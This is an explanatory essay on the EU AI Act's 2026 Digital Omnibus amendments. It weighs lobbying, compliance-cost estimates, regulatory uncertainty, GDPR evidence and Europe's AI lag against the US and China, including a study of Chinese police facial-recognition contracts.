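In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They did not ask for a pause in the bans, which had already applied for five months. The US government was also pressing for looser rules. Vice President JD Vance had criticised "excessive"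 European regulation that February, SpaceDaily reports.

In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech one year after the report, Draghi (2025) supported pausing the high-risk rules until the EU understood their drawbacks better. Delay also had a practical reason. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), Europe's standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules.

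American technology companies lobbied too. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) says Google and Meta were heavily involved, and reports 38 meetings between Meta and members of right-wing groups in the European Parliament. EDRi and its partners attribute another change, a partial exemption for AI in machinery, to intense pressure from industry and the German government.

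### From the proposal to the law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The table compares its main points with the original Act and with the final law, as the law firm Cooley summarises it.

| Matter | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards or similar aids exist, with a latest date | From 2 December 2027 |
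| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | The same approach, by August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | A softer duty, with official support |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
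| Prohibited practices | Eight | Eight | Ten |

The chief executives therefore got a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems, instead of the two years they had asked for, and no pause for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council introduced the two new bans, on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material.

The postponement could last much longer for some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 must meet the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. EDRi objects that this gives providers a reason to launch systems early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified, a deadline already in the 2024 Act. An agency that bought a welfare-fraud model in early 2027 could therefore run it for about three and a half years before the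 duties applied.

### Whether the bans cost Europe useful products

The cost estimates that dominated the debate did not include a separate figure for the bans. Draghi, who criticised much of Europe's digital regulation, said the bans had "landed without major complications".

Companies have said similar things to researchers. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. The study was supported by the German AI Association, an industry body with little reason to hide complaints. The forklift maker Jungheinrich spoke of a "broad consensus" on prohibiting certain systems, such as those for surveillance or profiling. One civil society group thought the bans helped innovation by making clear to start-ups which products Europe doesn't want.

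This evidence, from only 15 interviews, cannot show how many products Europe has lost to the bans. A forklift maker loses little from a ban on social scoring, and a founder who dropped an idea for a prohibited product is unlikely to appear in a study of working AI companies.

One of their interviewees, Carsten Kraus, described a product at risk: a customer might want a machine to stop automatically when a camera detects a certain facial expression on a person in front of it. Kraus found that customers did not know whether the EU allowed this. It probably does, since the ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for safety, and the Commission does not count pain as an emotion. If the customer gives up anyway, the loss comes from uncertainty about what the ban covers.

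Restricting live facial recognition has a clearer downside, because police in the EU cannot use it for most of the arrests that London's police make with it. This mainly affects policing, since sellers lose some potential customers at home but can still export the technology and sell it for permitted uses.

Losing a product also doesn't always make Europe as a whole worse off. Software that tracks employees' moods could make money for its maker and still leave the employees worse off. An economic case against the bans would have to show that what people give up is worth more than the protection they get, and nobody seems to have measured this.

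### What the high-risk duties cost

The best-known estimate, and one of the least reliable, comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* Mueller (2021) calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Haataja and Bryson call a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, though they also criticise the Commission's analysis.

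Mueller based his figure on a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), CEPS rejected his use of it. The study found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its maker didn't already meet any of the requirements. Mueller apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment expected up to 2025, although CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk.

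Correcting for this alone reduces the €31 billion to about €3.1 billion, or €620 million a year. The Commission's 2021 estimate was €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. The two estimates are therefore fairly close when they cover the same systems. The actual cost should be lower still for companies that already test and document their products.

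The estimates differ more for small companies. The Commission expected compliance to cost a provider of high-risk AI at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Mueller estimated up to €400,000 for a small business. The difference comes mostly from the quality management system, the internal procedures that a provider must have for checking its work. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

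Commission staff left this out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The staff said including it would be "misleading". Leaving it out is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but a start-up with five employees that sells software for screening job applicants may have no such procedures. Its costs could be 20 to 30 times the Commission's figure. The Act now allows smaller firms simpler procedures, which should reduce the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

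By November 2025 the European Commission had acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of actual compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. To estimate the cost of missing standards, it surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question on standards, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% by 50 to 80%, and 27% by 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure.

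The Commission turned these answers into an average increase of 34%. This matches the survey only if the 40% who gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%. The exact percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The Commission then multiplied its 34% by the 2021 cost estimate, which was also a rough guess, and concluded that postponing the duties would save €68 million to €204 million a year.

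The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save a total of €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of this came from easing the duty to ensure AI literacy, which applied to companies whether or not their systems were high-risk. The Commission assumed that the duty cost each of 222,750 companies up to €1,000 a year. It expected to save only €148,500 a year across the EU by no longer making providers register systems they considered exempt. Lawmakers rejected that change, which would have made it much harder for outsiders to notice a provider that had wrongly exempted itself.

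The Jacques Delors Centre criticises the Commission for counting savings but not costs. For example, if authorities cannot look up which systems exist, they must spend more on finding them. Companies that had already prepared for August 2026 may also have to adapt twice.

The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE gives a higher figure, estimating that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The group puts the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year, about 18 times as much, so even by its estimates the AI Act is a small part of what digital regulation costs European companies.

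Much of the burden may come from duplication. The German online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that one of the Act's main requirements overlapped by "more or less 90%" with existing banking rules. The Act therefore adds little protection in this area, but the bank may have to document the same work twice. Merging the two sets of paperwork would save money without removing any safeguard.

### Whether uncertainty deters investment

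Uncertainty could do more damage than compliance costs, because it can affect companies that the high-risk duties would never cover. Several companies told Hacker and colleagues that they limited or avoided high-risk uses of AI, and that customers were hesitant and investors sceptical. Tiplu, which sells software to hospitals, has a tool for drafting medical letters that is not a medical device. Buyers have still asked the company to promise that the product meets all legal requirements that may apply, now and in the future.

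These accounts show how uncertainty could reduce investment, but not by how much. One interviewee, Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment firm Empion, said that many users feared breaking the rules later, but that her company was not losing deals because of it. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, and contrasted this with the United States, where each state is considering its own rules. Without the AI Act, European companies might instead have faced uncertainty about differing national laws.

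The Commission's consultations suggest that companies want clearer rules more than fewer rules. In its panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied as a difficulty, while only 8% named bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. In the survey of volunteers, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. But a company that complains about unclear rules may still invest, so these answers do not measure lost investment.

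The best measurements concern an older law, the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to American companies, the number of weekly deals for EU companies fell by 17.6% after the law applied, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

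*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have had little value. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so releasing fewer of them also reduces the number that do.

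In his 2025 speech, Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20%. The figure matches an estimate by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used records from a large cloud computing provider and found that, after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable American firms. They inferred the increase in the cost of data from these reductions.

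Together, these studies are good evidence that a European digital law can reduce investment and innovation. They do not measure the privacy people gained, and the investment study covers only the first months, when companies were still working out what the law meant. Other differences between Europe and the United States could also explain part of the results.

The findings may not carry over to the AI Act, because the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data, whereas the Commission expects 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. But the GDPR itself affects AI developers, who need large amounts of public web data to train their models. Draghi named legal uncertainty over such data as a cause of costly delays. If he is right, postponing the AI Act's duties would not remove one of the main obstacles.

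The Digital Omnibus also created uncertainty. Until Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, companies could not know whether to finish their preparations or wait. The EU then published the law on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems. Zerhusen complained that companies that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because they spent money on compliance while others ignored the law. A late postponement makes that disadvantage worse and may lead companies to wait next time.

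### How far behind Europe is

Europe produces far fewer leading AI models than the United States or China. In 2024 the United States produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU three, according to Draghi. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, gives China 31 and France, Britain and Canada one each.

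Britain is a useful comparison because it left the EU before the AI Act existed. It kept most of the GDPR, so the comparison does not show what Europe would look like without strict data protection. But if the AI Act were the main obstacle, Britain should be doing clearly better than France. By this measure it is not, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

The Next Web reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) places the EU above China on private investment but far below the United States. Europe seems to produce fewer leading models than China despite attracting more private money. Lack of money alone cannot explain this, although Chinese developers also receive state support that private investment figures leave out.

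Compliance costs are tiny compared with these sums. Even DIGITALEUROPE's figure of €3.3 billion a year is little more than 1% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The gap is also older than the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have never applied. If the Act has contributed to Europe's lag, it must have done so mainly by discouraging people before those duties apply.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

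Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that critics blame regulation for problems with other causes. Europe still lacks a true single market for digital services, so a start-up that expands from Spain to Poland must deal with another language and legal system. European capital markets are smaller and more fragmented than American ones, which makes it harder for growing companies to raise large sums. European bankruptcy laws and attitudes to failure discourage founders from taking risks. Europe also attracts fewer talented immigrants than the United States, where immigrants have founded many of the leading technology companies.

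Draghi makes some of the same points, although he is much more critical of regulation. He wants a "28th regime", a single set of company rules that a start-up could choose instead of the 27 national ones. He also emphasises energy, which Bradford's argument leaves out. Natural gas costs nearly four times as much in the EU as in the United States, and industrial electricity more than twice as much. Electricity makes up up to 40% of a data centre's operating costs, so these prices matter a great deal to anyone who trains large models.

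A lack of capital probably explains more of Europe's gap in leading models than the AI Act does. Frontier models need enormous computing power, and the companies that pay for it are mostly American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors spent 14 times as much in 2025 alone. A European government could not easily replace private investment on that scale.

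The talent explanation may be weakening. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This gives Europe an opportunity, though the United States still has more AI talent than any other country.

Bradford's explanations do not rule out regulation as a partial cause. A fragmented market is partly a legal problem, as Draghi notes in criticising member states for adding their own rules to the GDPR. Investors may also avoid Europe partly because of its laws, in which case capital and regulation are not separate causes. But this argument supports making rules more uniform across Europe and gives little support for dropping the bans, which already apply in every member state.

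Leading models are also only one measure of success, because Europe could gain a great deal by using AI in its factories, whoever develops the models. Draghi notes that European firms hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation, yet only about 10% of manufacturers used AI in 2024. Industrial AI can count as high-risk under the AI Act when it controls the safety of a machine. The Omnibus reduced the resulting burden by moving machinery largely to its own sector's rules. EDRi warns that those rules are not designed for risks such as the monitoring of workers.

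### China as a regulated competitor

Draghi said that competitors in the United States and China were "far less constrained" than European ones. This is only partly true of China, where developers must get public chatbots through political tests and often wait months for approval. China still doubled its number of notable models in a year. The Next Web puts the American lead over China in model performance at less than three percentage points.

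China's record therefore suggests that heavy regulation does not always stop a country from competing in AI, though Chinese companies might have advanced faster without it. China also combines its rules with subsidies. It leaves companies freer to sell AI to the police and other state bodies, while European companies must follow strict rules without that kind of customer.

The Chinese police may also have helped the companies they buy from by giving them access to data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), by three of the four economists who studied protests and police purchases, examines this possibility. Facial recognition software improves with more training data, and the Chinese police have far more video of faces than any company. A company that wins a police contract may gain access to this video and can then use what it learns to improve products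 for shops, banks or other customers.

To test this, the economists collected data on Chinese facial recognition companies and their contracts with public security agencies. Some of the agencies could collect a lot of surveillance video, and others could collect little. The economists compared how much software the companies released before and after winning each kind of contract. Companies that won contracts with the agencies that could collect more video later developed substantially more commercial software than those that won contracts with the other agencies.

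The comparison is persuasive because both groups won police contracts, so money and prestige alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Agencies with many cameras may still have chosen more promising companies. The study covers only facial recognition and shows a gain for the companies, not for society as a whole. It does not deduct the harm to people whose faces the police recorded.

The EU probably gives up some of this gain through its bans. European police are allowed to use live facial recognition for only a few purposes, so they buy less of it and companies see less video. The ban on untargeted scraping also stops companies from using AI to build face databases from CCTV footage. But Article 5 does not prohibit software for searching recorded video, so European police could still buy it.

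Data protection law is probably the larger obstacle. Even without Article 5, a European police force could not simply let a contractor train commercial products on footage collected to fight crime. Repealing the bans would therefore not give European companies the access that Chinese ones have had, unless the EU also weakened its limits on reusing personal data.

Governments hold other data that could help AI developers, such as traffic, weather and energy records. Sharing these would not require filming people's faces, and Article 5 does not prohibit it. It is uncertain whether such data would help as much as police video helped Chinese companies, because the study did not test this.
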